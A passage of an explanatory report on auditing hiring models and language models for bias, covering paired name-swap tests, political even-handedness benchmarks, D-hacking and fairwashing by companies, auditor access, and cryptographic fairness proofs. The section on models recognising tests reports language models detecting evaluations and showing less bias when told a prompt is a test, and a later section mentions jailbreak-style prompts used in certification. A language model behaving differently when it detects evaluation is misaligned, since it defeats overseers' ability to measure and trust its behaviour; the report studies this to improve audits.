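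The distinction may matter less to a court than to a scientist. An employer who rejects Black applicants because their names suggest poverty still treats them worse. Kline and colleagues expect courts to regard a defence based on assumed productivity as a pretext.

Test results can also depend on how the test signals a person's group. For *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026), Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues sent three models 14.8 million requests for medical, legal and salary advice. They signalled the user's race by a first name, an earlier conversation, dialect or an explicit label such as "Black male". Names and earlier conversations usually produced little or no average gap between Black and white users. Dialect and labels often produced a gap, and for GPT-5.2's legal advice the direction of the gap depended on the signal.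 In general, changing the signal altered the answers more than changing the race did. A test that uses only names could therefore miss a model that gives worse advice to people who write in African American English.

### Bare prompts and realistic tasks

An employer's real prompt is likely to contain much more than a template. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, began with simple prompts that told the model not to discriminate, and found gaps between groups close to zero. They then added a company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With details from Meta's page, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black candidates by six to nine percentage points. The gap for Mistral Small, an open model, rose from two points to 11. Across all the realistic prompts, the largest gaps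 were about 12 points, and they consistently favoured Black over white candidates and female over male candidates.

The effect was hard to predict. When the commercial models had to explain their reasoning before deciding, the racial gap disappeared, but it came back when they were also told to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Removing the language about diversity from Meta's description made little difference. The explanations never mentioned race or gender, even for CVs where changing the group had reversed the decision, so an auditor who read them instead of comparing the decisions would have missed the bias.

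The format of a question can also affect the score. Tang, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores*, gave 13 models the same multiple-choice questions about social groups in 22 formats, such as with lettered or numbered options, and ran each format five times. For a typical model and topic, the format explained between 55% and 90% of the variation in the score, depending on the measure, and random variation between runs explained the rest. One model's bias score for questions about physical appearance was 0.122 in one format and −0.002 in another, where zero means no bias.

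Even a stable score may not predict how a model behaves in use. Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Language Models*, compared three benchmark tests of gender stereotypes about occupations with three realistic writing tasks. One benchmark measured whether a model was more likely to continue the words "accountant is" with a male or a female word, while one realistic task was to write a bedtime story about a child who grows up to be an accountant. Across seven models, choosing the model with the least biased benchmark score was no better than choosing at random. Results from the realistic tasks hardly agreed with one another either, so making a test more realistic does not make its result apply to other uses. Hartmann and colleagues, whose query-saving method uses real comments and biographies, also criticise template tests for being remote from real use.

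These findings support improving paired tests rather than abandoning them, since Karvonen and Marks used a paired test to find the hidden gaps. An auditor can improve the test by using the employer's actual prompt, job descriptions and past applications, and swapping the names in them.

### When a model recognises the test

Human recruiters rarely know that an application is part of an experiment, but language models can often detect a test. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models 746 records of conversations and tasks, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Given one record of each kind, the models would rate the test record as the more test-like one 76% to 89% of the time. Within each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that the internal activity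 of six open models also differs between test prompts and real ones.

A model that can recognise a test may still behave the same in one. *Value Leakage* (2026) provides more direct evidence that behaviour changes. It measured how much models' own values bias their answers, and found that this bias fell greatly in almost every model whose results it shows when a sentence was added stating that the prompt was part of an evaluation. This was not a demographic bias, but a bias between groups could shrink in the same way.

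Paired tests are especially easy to recognise when the auditor shows the matched candidates side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran asked their models to rank four applicants with identical files and different names. The models ranked all four equally every time. When asked what the request was for, they called it a test of fairness or bias in 89% of cases. But the models also ranked candidates equally when only a hobby differed, so they may have tied the applicants just because the files were identical. The result doesn't show how the models would rank applicants who are not identical.

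Vohra and Ravikiran therefore disguised the test by mixing stronger and weaker files, with each race appearing equally often at each level of quality. The models' responses then mentioned, unprompted, that it was a fairness test only 2% of the time. Disguising the test had made disparities several times larger in the earlier work on charitable aid, but Vohra and Ravikiran still found no significant gap in hiring.

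A model that treats groups equally in an obvious test may not do so in ordinary use, because it may have recognised the test. A gap that appears even in an obvious test is harder to dismiss. Recognising a test might also lead a model to favour minority candidates, which could explain some of the results above. But Karvonen and Marks found larger gaps as their prompts became more realistic, which counts against this explanation. Auditors can best guard against recognition by swapping names in real applications and submitting each version separately, so that nothing in the request distinguishes it from ordinary work.

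### Political even-handedness

Developers now use similar tests to measure whether a model treats political views evenly. Even treatment of political views is a more contested norm than equal treatment by race. A name is irrelevant to whether someone can do a job, so changing it should not change the model's answer. But two political claims can differ in how well the evidence supports them, and then a truthful model should answer them differently.

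For *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), OpenAI wrote roughly 500 prompts on 100 topics, with versions of each question that range from liberal to conservative and from neutral to emotionally charged. Another language model grades each answer for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying the user's slant, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side without being asked to, and refusing to engage without good reason. OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in real use showed signs of political bias. Most conversations aren't about politics, so the share among political answers must be higher.

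Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 matched pairs of prompts on 150 topics, with the two prompts in each pair coming from opposing political positions. A grading model compares the two answers for depth, engagement and quality of argument. Anthropic separately measures how often answers acknowledge opposing views and how often the model refuses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was even-handed in 94% of pairs, GPT-5 in 89% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 97%.

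The two definitions can lead to opposite results. A model that adopted each user's politics to the same degree could do well on Anthropic's comparison, because the two answers would match, but OpenAI's grader would mark it down for amplifying slants and stating opinions. Both companies designed their own tests and used their own models as graders, although Anthropic also checked its results with an OpenAI grader.

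The US government has made neutrality a condition of selling language models to federal agencies. An executive order of July 2025 requires these models to be truthful and "ideologically neutral", which includes not favouring "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Critics can reasonably object that using DEI as the example is itself partisan. In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to write the requirements into contracts and to obtain documents about the model, including its acceptable-use policy, and a way for users to report answers that break the rules. It did not prescribe a test or a pass mark. An agency that compared OpenAI's and Anthropic's published scores would be comparing results based on different definitions of neutrality.

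## How audited numbers get gamed

A company that needs a good audit result has a reason to improve the number the auditor reports. It may in good faith build a model that scores better, or it may report only its best results or give the auditor false information. All three can improve the number more than they improve the treatment of applicants, but the remedies differ.

### When a measure becomes a target

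In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once a government uses them for control. Goodhart's law now refers to the broader claim that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

In the warehouse example, the employer's model selected 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, and six of the women it rejected would have done the job well. If the developer adjusts the model to select ten more women, the impact ratio rises from 0.6 to 0.8. The ten might include the six capable women, which would correct real mistakes. But if all ten are unsuited to the job, the capable women still get no interview. The ratio rises by the same amount either way, so a developer who looks only at the ratio cannot tell which happened.

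Chance can also inflate the number. Suppose a developer trains 100 equally accurate models. Each selects about half of the men, and their true parity gaps average 14 percentage points, with a standard deviation of two. The developer tests them all on 500 men and 500 women, which adds a chance error of about three points to each measured gap, and picks the model with the smallest gap. On average, that model will have a measured gap of about five points and an impact ratio of about 0.9. It came first partly because it is fairer than the others and partly because it was lucky with this sample, and the luck does not carry over to new people. Among new applicants its gap will be about 11 points and its ratio about 0.77, which fails the four-fifths rule. The search cut the measured gap by nine points but the true gap by less than three. (This assumes that the models' chance errors are independent.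 Models tested on the same people share some of their errors, so the false gain would usually be smaller.)

The developer in this example has done nothing dishonest and may believe the five-point figure. Getting the true figure requires testing the chosen model on people whose data was not used to choose it.

Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, tested whether picking the version of a model with the smallest parity gap on one set of people also reduces the gap on new people. For each type of model, they trained 10,000 versions, changing only the random sample of training data or the random starting point. They then drew 100 versions, picked the one with the smallest gap on one set of people, and measured its gap on another set. They repeated this 2,000 times. On the Adult census data, the chosen version's gap on new people was smaller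 than the average version's by 4.5 points for decision trees, 1.7 for logistic regression and about one point or less for random forests, which combine many trees.

On German Credit, a much smaller set of loan applicants, no reduction was statistically significant. The version that looked fairest was the fairest of the 100 on new people in 0.4% to 1.75% of trials, compared with 1% for a random pick. The gaps in this dataset were small from the start, so there was little to gain, but a developer who reported the first measurement would still have claimed an improvement.

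### Reporting only the best result

A company can also run many tests and publish the most flattering result. *D-Hacking* (Black, Gillis and Hall, 2024) named this practice after p-hacking, in which researchers analyse their data in different ways until something looks significant. D-hacking, short for discrimination-hacking, means choosing models because they look fair on particular samples, even though the result may not hold for other people. It can be deliberate or accidental.

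To demonstrate this, researchers trained four types of model on Boston mortgage applications, using software meant to reduce the parity gap between men and women. They did this for ten random splits of the data into training and test sets.

| Type of model | Average gap over ten divisions | Gap in the division that most favoured logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 10.6 points | 12.8 points |
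| Logistic regression | 20.1 points | 6.7 points |
| Random forest | 9.5 points | 10.9 points |
| Support vector machine | 9.0 points | 8.4 points |

Logistic regression had by far the largest average gap, but a company that published only the last column could present it as the fairest of the four models. On the German Credit data, logistic regression had an average gap of 9.2 points and a best result of 0.8.

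A company can game an audit with a single model by varying how the model is tested. Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2024) showed that changes to the evaluation alone can make one model's fairness score vary widely. The more versions of a test the company tries, the more likely it is to pass one. If a model has a 10% chance of passing any single test by luck, it has a 65% chance of passing at least one of ten independent tests.

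Black, Gillis and Hall want companies to report confidence intervals and results from several splits of the data, as many developers already do for accuracy. They also propose that companies record every analysis they run and register their fairness tests in advance. Registration works less well here than in a medical trial, because the company may already have the data when it registers the plan. A regulator could avoid this problem by testing the model on its own test population, which the company has never seen.

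US courts have long required people who allege disparate impact to show that a disparity is not a product of chance or of a convenient comparison group. This is a good legal argument for applying the same scrutiny to a company that claims its model is fair, because the company is making the same kind of statistical claim.

### Why regulators want developers to search anyway

Regulators would do more harm than good if they tried to prevent D-hacking by discouraging developers from comparing models on fairness at all. In *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) point out that developers can usually build many models that perform equally well but make different decisions. A company that deploys the first accurate model it finds may therefore be rejecting people for no business reason. They contend that when a system has a disparate impact, there is almost always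 a less discriminatory algorithm (LDA), a model that serves the company's purpose equally well with a smaller disparity.

This matters for the last step of a disparate-impact case, in which rejected applicants can win by pointing to a better alternative. Applicants rarely have the data or skills to build one. Black, Koepke and colleagues would therefore require the company to show that it made a reasonable search for less discriminatory algorithms before it deployed the model. They also want new regulations to require a search during development. According to Laufer and colleagues, who cite guidance from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and New Jersey's attorney general, several federal and state regulators had told companies to search by early 2025.

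Laufer and colleagues conclude that measured numbers alone cannot define a less discriminatory alternative (LDA). They describe a rule that selects exactly the right people in the company's development data and then selects everyone who applied after deployment. The rule has perfect accuracy on the first dataset and no disparity on the second, yet no employer could use it. A very flexible model could achieve something similar less obviously by memorising its data. Rather than rely on the measured numbers alone, a court should ask whether one can reasonably expect the alternative to be at least as accurate on new people, with a significantly smaller disparity. The court should be more suspicious of an alternative that is much more complex than the company's model, because complex models are more prone to memorising.

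The court would also have to decide which data to use. Suppose a company develops two models that look equally fair and deploys one. A year of real applications then shows that the other would have had a smaller gap. This is a good reason to switch models, but weak evidence that the company did anything wrong, because it could not have known. Laufer and colleagues leave it to the courts to resolve this conflict between fixing future decisions and judging past conduct.

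A company might also object that a smaller gap would cost it accuracy. In the warehouse example a perfect model would select the 50 capable men and the 30 capable women, so perfect accuracy does require a gap of 20 points. But the employer's model is far from perfect. Laufer and colleagues score a model by the share of suitable people it selects minus a weighted share of the unsuitable people it selects. With a weight of one, the employer's model scores

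64/80 − 16/120 = 0.67

A rule that selected all 80 suitable applicants and 20 unsuited women would have no gap, and would score

80/80 − 20/120 = 0.83

Only a company whose model scores above 0.83 could argue that closing the gap must make the model worse. For this employer, a rule with no gap and at least the same score exists in theory, but the calculation does not show that anyone could find one using only the information available before hiring.

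Laufer and colleagues also prove that finding the *least* discriminatory model is computationally intractable in general. But a company that knows the statistics of the whole population can efficiently find a model as close to the best as a court might require. Real companies have only a sample, so *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) proposes a statistical test of whether an LDA exists. The null hypothesis is that none does, so a company with little data would probably pass even if one exists, as with the ordinary test for a parity gap.

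An honest search and D-hacking can involve the same steps, with the developer training many models and keeping the one with the best number. They differ in whether the company then tests the chosen model on fresh data and reports that result. An auditor can insist on this without discouraging the search. Laufer and colleagues add that courts should not punish a company just for considering and rejecting a model that later proves less discriminatory. When they searched among 100 random forests trained on resampled Adult data, the one they picked was the fairest on new people only 37% of the time. A company searching in good faith would therefore often reject a fairer model, and penalizing it for that would mainly discourage companies from searching.

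### What an auditor can guarantee if the company is dishonest

Fairwashing means making an unfair system appear fair to an auditor or the public. An auditee could choose the data it hands over so that the system looks better than it is, or give the auditor different answers from those it gives customers. Researchers have already received unreliable data from large platforms. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) mentions inconsistencies that scientists found in data Meta had shared with them. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) reports that, in the 2024 European elections, researchers found that TikTok's official data interface differed significantly from its public one. These discrepancies may have been errors, but an auditor using only the official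 source would have missed them.

In the mildest form of dishonesty, a company answers truthfully during the audit and changes its model afterwards. Yan and Zhang's query-saving method protects against this because its estimate holds for every model in the company's declared family that gives the same answers to the audit's queries. They call such an estimate manipulation-proof. The auditor can later repeat some of the queries to check that the answers have stayed the same. But the method requires the company to declare its model family truthfully. The original software also handles only two groups, so Ajarra and Basu could not run it on a dataset with four.

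The guarantee weakens as the family becomes more flexible. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, consider a family so flexible that it can produce any pattern of decisions. An answer about one applicant then reveals nothing about the next, and the range of parity gaps that the company could still have is

2 − (share of men queried + share of women queried)

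With 500 men and 500 women, an auditor who queries 50 of each is left with a range of 1.8, out of a maximum of 2. The company could later select all of the remaining men and none of the remaining women, or the reverse, without contradicting any earlier answer. To reduce the range to 0.1, the auditor would have to query 95% of them. No strategy for choosing whom to query can do better than random sampling. The same is true if the auditor doesn't know which model family the company uses.

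Real models have limited flexibility, so Godinot and colleagues also tested four common types in 500 configurations, with an audit that covered 10% of each dataset. On the larger datasets, simple linear models gave the company little room to change its parity gap. The most flexible tree-based models allowed almost the full range of gaps on the Adult data. On a dataset of only 395 students, even simple models could fit nearly any pattern, which made them hard to audit. The researchers conclude that regulators need more than black-box access.

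These are limits on what one audit can guarantee about the company's next model. A random sample still gives a valid estimate for the model tested, and a second sample a few months later will do the same for its replacement. For flexible models, repeated testing therefore protects better than cleverly chosen queries.

None of this helps if the company gives false answers during the audit. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues propose that auditors collect cases for which they know the correct answer. If a company alters its answers to close a parity gap, some of them will usually become wrong, and too many wrong answers will reveal the manipulation. The paper proves that a company that knows what the auditor expects can always find answers that look both fair and honest, so the auditor must keep these cases secret.

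A company can still cheat when the test cases are secret, because the auditor has to allow for honest mistakes. Suppose the auditor tolerates errors in 20% of cases and the company's real model is wrong in 12%. The company could then falsify another 8% of its answers, which is enough to shift the parity gap by 16 points if the sample is half men and half women. In experiments with employment records from Minnesota and photographs of celebrities, a company could typically hide 10 to 20 points of the gap. Larger audits, of up to 5,000 cases, reduced the hidden amount to almost nothing when the task was to recognise a smile, which models do with few errors. For the other tasks, some unfairness stayed hidden at every audit size. Predicting who will do a job well is much harder than recognising a smile, so the method would probably give a weak guarantee for hiring.

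### Checking the company's answers against another source

Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues show that a company can pass a fairness test on a single interface that it controls, however many queries the auditor sends, without leaving any trace of manipulation in the answers. An auditor does not need those answers to be correct if it can find out what decisions customers actually received. In their scheme, revised in 2026, the auditor queries the company's audit interface and compares a sample of the answers with an independent source, such as the public website.

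The two sources need not match perfectly. An audit interface might have a field for gender while the public website shows only a first name, so the auditor has to guess gender from the name. If the guesses are right 94.2% of the time, an honest company will still produce about seven mismatches in 127 comparisons. The auditor calculates how many mismatches chance could plausibly produce and accuses the company of manipulation only if there are more. The error rate of the guesses must come from outside sources, such as a census, because a company that supplied it could overstate it to hide manipulation.

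The researchers simulated this with census data and a model whose impact ratio for women was 0.24. The simulated company falsified just enough answers to appear to meet the four-fifths rule. When the auditor spent 127 of 750 queries on comparisons, it detected the manipulation 70% of the time. About 340 comparisons raised this to 100% but left fewer queries for estimating the impact ratio. The paper calls the company's dilemma inescapable, which is too strong for the audit with 127 comparisons because it missed 30% of manipulations. The auditor's method also fails if the company recognises the auditor on its public website.

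The scheme judges fairness and honesty separately. This is an advantage because a company can lie about a model that is fair, and a regulator may want to penalise the lie anyway. The researchers recommend that regulators secure access to the interfaces customers use, because current EU law focuses on the special interfaces for auditors.

### How much access an auditor needs

Companies often resist giving auditors access to a model's internals, and auditors often ask for it. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, published a study in November that measures what such access is worth compared with more data or more computing power. They simulated auditors by training small neural networks, called probes, to carry out an audit. They then varied three things:

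- **access**, from the model's decision alone, to its raw score, to the intermediate calculations in its hidden layers
- **data**, the number of queries
- **computing power**, the number of adjustable values in the probe

They trained every combination 64 times with different random choices.

In the first task, the probe estimated a model's parity gap. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers on artificial data with five inputs, including group membership, and adjusted the training so that the gaps varied widely. They trained the probe on 1,155 of these models, with between four and 100 queries per model, and then used it to estimate the gaps of models that were not in its training set.

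The second task was to detect false answers. The researchers trained another 1,500 small classifiers on artificial data. Half of the answers were honest, and in the other half the developer reported the model's response for a different person than the one the auditor had asked about. The probe classified each response as honest or false from a single query and response. For the third task, the researchers tested whether probes could detect lies, such as a false reply about whether a statement is true, by four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters.

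The researchers scored detection by AUROC (also called AUC), which here measures how well the probe ranks false answers above honest ones. Random guessing scores 0.50 and a perfect probe scores 1.

| What the auditor gets more of | Estimating a parity gap | Detecting false answers | Detecting a language model's lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Error falls by 4 to 10 points, given a fairly large probe | Helps up to about 100 queries per model | AUROC rises by about 0.17 without hidden layers and 0.06 with them |
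| Computing power | Error falls by 2 to 10 points | Rarely helps, except with the smallest probes | AUROC rises by at most 0.035 |
| Access | Error falls by 1 to 3 points | AUROC rises from 0.50 to about 0.69 on average | AUROC rises by about 0.13 with the first hidden layer and little after that |

Data and computing power mattered most for estimating the parity gap. This makes sense because the gap is the difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the outputs contain the necessary information. With 100 queries and a large probe, decisions alone gave an accurate estimate. But the benefit of computing power is partly a product of the experiment's design, because the probe had to learn from examples how to subtract one selection rate from another, which a real auditor can do on paper.

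Access mattered most for detecting false answers. When the probe saw only decisions, its AUROC stayed at about 0.50, no better than guessing, regardless of its size or the number of queries. A bare "yes" or "no" contains no sign of whose application produced it. Adding the raw score raised the AUROC by 0.08 on average. The hidden layer nearest the output added another 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input 0.05. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the layer nearest the input retains details about the person that later layers have discarded. With full access, the AUROC averaged about 0.69. That average includes audits with very few queries, and the best probes did better, but such a score is too weak for an auditor to accuse a company of lying.

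These figures come from tiny models and artificial data, so they are a poor guide to how much access an auditor of a commercial hiring tool would need. The probes also trained on the same kind of false answer they later had to detect. In the lie-detection task, probes with full access and the most data averaged an AUROC of 0.99 on the type of lie they had trained on but only 0.67 on other types. A detector for falsified audit answers might lose accuracy in the same way if a company falsified its answers using a method the detector hadn't trained on.

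The auditor in the two-source scheme saw only decisions and still detected most manipulations, because an independent source showed what customers had received. The probes used by Goyal and colleagues had no such record to compare the answers with, so their study does not show that auditors need internals to catch a dishonest company. They conclude only that rules on audits should specify access, data and computing power together, according to the purpose of the audit. A company that wants to protect its trade secrets could offer an auditor more queries instead of internals. That would be reasonable if the auditor is estimating a parity gap, but not if the auditor suspects false answers and has no second source.

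### Testing without warning

Most of these difficulties arise because the company knows it is being audited. Regulators currently notify platforms before an audit, according to Garcia Bourrée and colleagues in the 2025 paper. An auditor who applies unannounced as an ordinary customer gets the same answers as other customers. Kline and colleagues used this approach when they sent fictitious applications to large employers, and it works for any hiring model that screens applications from the public. The auditor has to avoid recognisable patterns, such as hundreds of similar applications from one address.

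Invented customers are less practical where a company verifies identity, as banks do. The auditor can instead ask a random sample of real applicants what decision they received and compare their answers with the company's records. If the company has misreported 5% of its decisions, a sample of 60 applicants has about a 95% chance of including at least one misreported decision. This method requires applicants to remember the decision correctly or to have kept the decision letter. To detect applicants missing from the company's records, the auditor would have to find them independently.

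A company can also commit cryptographically to one model before the audit, so that the auditor can tell whether customers later get decisions from the same model.

A company can fit its model to secret test data without seeing a single case, because each verdict gives it some information about the test. Black, Gillis and Hall note that developers have done this with hidden test sets in accuracy competitions, and they recommend that regulators replace the data regularly or use several sets. A company that revises and resubmits its model until it passes is picking the luckiest of many models on one sample, even if it is optimising honestly. A regulator can prevent this by drawing new cases for every attempt, or by limiting the number of attempts and publishing how many the company needed.

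## Mathematical and cryptographic proofs of fairness

An auditor who can only query a model sees some of its answers and has to estimate the rest. An auditor with access to the model's internal rules can sometimes prove a statement about its behavior on every possible input. Cryptography lets a company prove such a statement to outsiders without showing them the model. These proofs rule out arithmetic mistakes and several kinds of cheating, but each depends on assumptions that the proof does not check.

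### Proving a claim about a whole population

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a written specification. *Fairness as a Program Property* (2016) applied it to group fairness. The verifier takes as input the decision-making program and a population model, which is a formal description of how common each combination of characteristics is. The paper envisages that a government agency could publish the population model, perhaps from census data, and that employers would have to measure their programs against it.

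A program that selects everyone with at least five years of experience can provably pass or fail the four-fifths rule, depending on the population model. If men's experience is spread evenly between zero and ten years in the model and women's between zero and eight, the program selects 50% of men and 37.5% of women. The impact ratio is 0.75, so the program fails. If both sexes have the same range, the ratio is 1 and the program passes.

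FairSquare, the tool in *Quantifying Program Bias* (2017), automates this calculation for more complicated programs. It determines which inputs lead to selection and what share of each group has those inputs. It solved 32 of 39 test problems, proving 21 programs fair and 11 unfair. Every program it could solve was fair under a population model that treated characteristics as independent. Many were unfair under models that included correlations, although none of the decision trees used sex as an input.

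*Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* (2018) describes VeriFair, a tool that trades absolute certainty for speed. It draws simulated applicants from the population model and stops when a bound on sampling error is tight enough to determine whether the system meets the fairness criterion. Simulating applicants takes little compute, so the tool can draw enough of them to make a wrong verdict extremely unlikely, and it could handle a much larger neural network than earlier verifiers. However, drawing more applicants cannot correct a population model that misdescribes the real ones.

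### Proving that one person's group made no difference

Certified individual fairness is a guarantee for one person: no permitted change to that person's protected attributes would alter the decision. Consider a model that selects anyone who scores at least 70, where

score = test result − 8 × s

and s is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man. A woman with a test result of 90 scores 82, and a man with the same result scores 90. The model selects both, so the company can certify that her sex did not affect the decision. A woman with a result of 75 scores only 67 and gets rejected, while a man with 75 would be selected, so no certificate is possible for her.

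The certificate can also include a radius, which is how much the other features can change without altering the decision for either sex. With a result of 90, a man could lose 20 points and a woman 12 before reaching the threshold, so the radius is 12.

A personal certificate also establishes little about the model. The model in this example deducts eight points from every woman, yet every woman with a result below 70 or of at least 78 can get a valid certificate. If the model instead deducted eight points for a career break, sex would not be an input and everyone could get a certificate. An auditor could add career breaks to the list of attributes that must not matter, but would first have to decide that they are irrelevant to the job.

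In a neural network, the effect of sex is harder to isolate. *FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) uses the fact that a common type of network divides the possible inputs into regions and applies a linear rule within each. For each value of the protected attributes, the algorithm starts at the applicant's features and searches outward, region by region, until the decision changes. It then reports a cautious estimate of the smallest of these distances. The algorithm printed in the paper does not compare the decisions for the different groups, though it needs to. In the example above, the distances at a test result of 75 are five points for a man and three for a woman, so the smallest distance would suggest a radius of three even though the applicant's sex decides the outcome.

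### Statistical certificates for language models

Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) write in *Lumos* that exact methods do not scale to current language models. The bounds become too loose to be useful, and the developers of many leading models do not release the weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The researchers regard statistical certificates as the strongest guarantee attainable in practice. Such a certificate bounds how often a model behaves well, at a stated level of confidence.

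*Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind called LLMCert-B. It starts from a set of prompts that differ only in the group they mention, such as requests to complete a sentence about a man or a woman in some profession. The system puts the same randomly drawn text before every prompt. Some of these texts are meaningless, and others are variations on known jailbreaks, which are instructions that get a model to ignore its safety training. A separate program, the bias detector, then labels the set of answers as biased or unbiased.

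The system repeats this 50 times and computes a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval, which contains the true rate of unbiased answers in at least 95% of such experiments. If all 50 sets are unbiased, the lower bound p is the value for which

p⁵⁰ = 0.025

so p is about 0.93. Even a perfect result therefore leaves room for bias in 7% of cases. Raising the lower bound to 99% would take about 370 samples without a single biased set.

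The table gives results for gender bias, averaged over 250 sets of prompts. The models date from 2023 and 2024.

| Model | Unbiased with no added text | Bounds with random text | Bounds with jailbreak variations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.6% | 93–100% | 92–100% |
| GPT-4 | 99.8% | 92–100% | 80–96% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 99.2% | 92–100% | 60–83% |
| GPT-3.5 | 99.5% | 92–100% | 44–67% |
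| Mistral 7B | 100.0% | 92–100% | 22–42% |

On an ordinary benchmark, these models would have looked almost equally unbiased. Their differences appeared only under jailbreaks, which an employer's own prompts are unlikely to contain. A certificate for a hiring tool would have to draw on that employer's prompts. Lumos, a programming language designed by Chaudhary and colleagues, lets auditors specify exactly which prompts a certificate covers.

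The detector is a weaker point because it agreed with human judgements of gender bias in only 76% of cases. The interval bounds how often the detector finds no bias, which may therefore differ considerably from how often people would find none. Several models also did well partly by refusing to answer, which counts as unbiased.

*Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) takes another approach for language models that grade or assess people. It guarantees that any sufficiently large bias will be indistinguishable from noise, without needing a list of possible biases. The paper suggests that such models could then assess loan candidates. The guarantee is less attractive if the noise is large, because scores that are mostly noise treat groups alike but carry little information about the people being assessed.

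### Proving fairness without revealing the model

A company that wants to keep its model secret can use a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. In a simple example, a colour-blind person shows a friend a red ball and a green ball, hides them behind their back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. The friend, who can see the colours, says whether the balls have changed places, and the two repeat the test many times. If the balls were identical, the friend could only guess, and would be right 20 times in a row about once in a million attempts. The colour-blind person therefore becomes convinced that the balls differ without learning which is red. Cryptographers have extended the principle to long calculations on hidden numbers, such as the weights of a model.

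In FairProof, the company and an applicant go through four steps:

1. Before using the model, the company publishes a commitment, a string of characters computed from the weights. The string does not reveal the weights, and the company cannot feasibly find different weights that match it.
2. The applicant submits an application and receives a decision and a fairness radius.
3. The company sends a proof that it computed both from the committed weights.
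4. The applicant's software checks the proof, which takes seconds.

If every applicant checks against the same commitment, the company cannot secretly use a different model for some of them. On German Credit data, Yadav and colleagues took an average of 1.17 minutes to generate each 43.5-kilobyte proof. Their networks had only two hidden layers, with eight and two units in the largest network. They acknowledge that the method may not be feasible for very large models.

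*OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) proves group fairness instead and avoids the wait for applicants. The company first commits to a model and a dataset and proves that the parity gap on that dataset is within a tolerance. When the company later decides on a real application, the applicant sends the auditor a digital fingerprint of the application and the decision, which reveals neither to the auditor. This exchange takes about a quarter of a second.

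At the audit, the company commits to its records of all the decisions and proves that their parity gap is within the tolerance. The auditor then picks ν decisions at random from each group. For each of these, the company must prove that the committed model made the decision and that the record matches the applicant's fingerprint. If cheating has changed the measured gap by ε, the chance of catching it is at least

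1 − (1 − ε/2)^ν

To move the gap by ε, the company must shift at least one group's selection rate by at least ε/2, so it must tamper with at least that share of the group's decisions. With 3,800 checks per group, a company that hides one percentage point of the gap has at most a 1 in 190 million chance of escaping detection. If it hides a quarter of a point, the chance is just under 1%.

OATH therefore deals with two of the problems that dishonest companies create for auditors, switching models and altering records. It still assumes that applicants are real people who supply truthful data, and that nobody colludes. It achieves parity by setting a separate score threshold for each group. US law forbids employers to use different cut-off scores on employment tests by race or sex, so an employer there could break the law by using a model it had proved fair in this way.

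### Larger models, looser claims

Most of the cost of these systems comes from proving individual decisions. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *FairZK*, avoid this by proving an upper bound on the gap from the weights and a few statistics about the population, with no test cases. For a simple model (logistic regression) with one feature, the bound is

gap in average scores ≤ ¼ × |w| × δ + ½ × |w| × Δ

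Here w is the feature's weight, δ is the difference between the two groups' averages, and Δ is the furthest anyone is from their own group's average. If w is 1, δ is 0.2 and Δ is 1, the bound is 0.55, but the true gap would be at most 0.05 if the groups differed only by that shift in their averages. A company could therefore prove a correct bound that is far too loose to certify its model as fair. Zhang and colleagues report that their bounds closely track the measured fairness of models, so the bounds are more useful for comparing models than for passing or failing one.

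The bound also applies to average scores, and groups with similar average scores can have very different selection rates. If a model gave every man 0.51 and every woman 0.49, the average scores would differ by 0.02, but a threshold of 0.5 would select all the men and none of the women.

The table compares proving times. It includes zkLLM, a system that proves a language model produced a particular output and does not address fairness.

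| System | What the company proves | Model size | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairProof | One applicant's decision and radius | 130 parameters | About 4 minutes per decision, as reported by Franzese and colleagues |
| OATH | Parity gap across all decisions | Logistic regression | About 83 minutes per audit, with 7,600 checks |
| OATH | Parity gap across all decisions | 42.5 million parameters | 9.7 seconds per decision on average (estimated) |
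| FairZK | Upper bound on the gap in average scores | 47 million parameters | 343 seconds |
| zkLLM | One output of a language model | 13 billion parameters | 15 minutes |

At zkLLM's speed, the 7,600 checks of an OATH audit would take 79 days. A company could shorten this by running many machines at once, but the leading language models probably have far more than 13 billion parameters. Researchers are still working on the problem. *Certified but Private* (2026), for example, is about scalable proofs of guarantees for neural networks.

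### Correct proofs and misleading certificates

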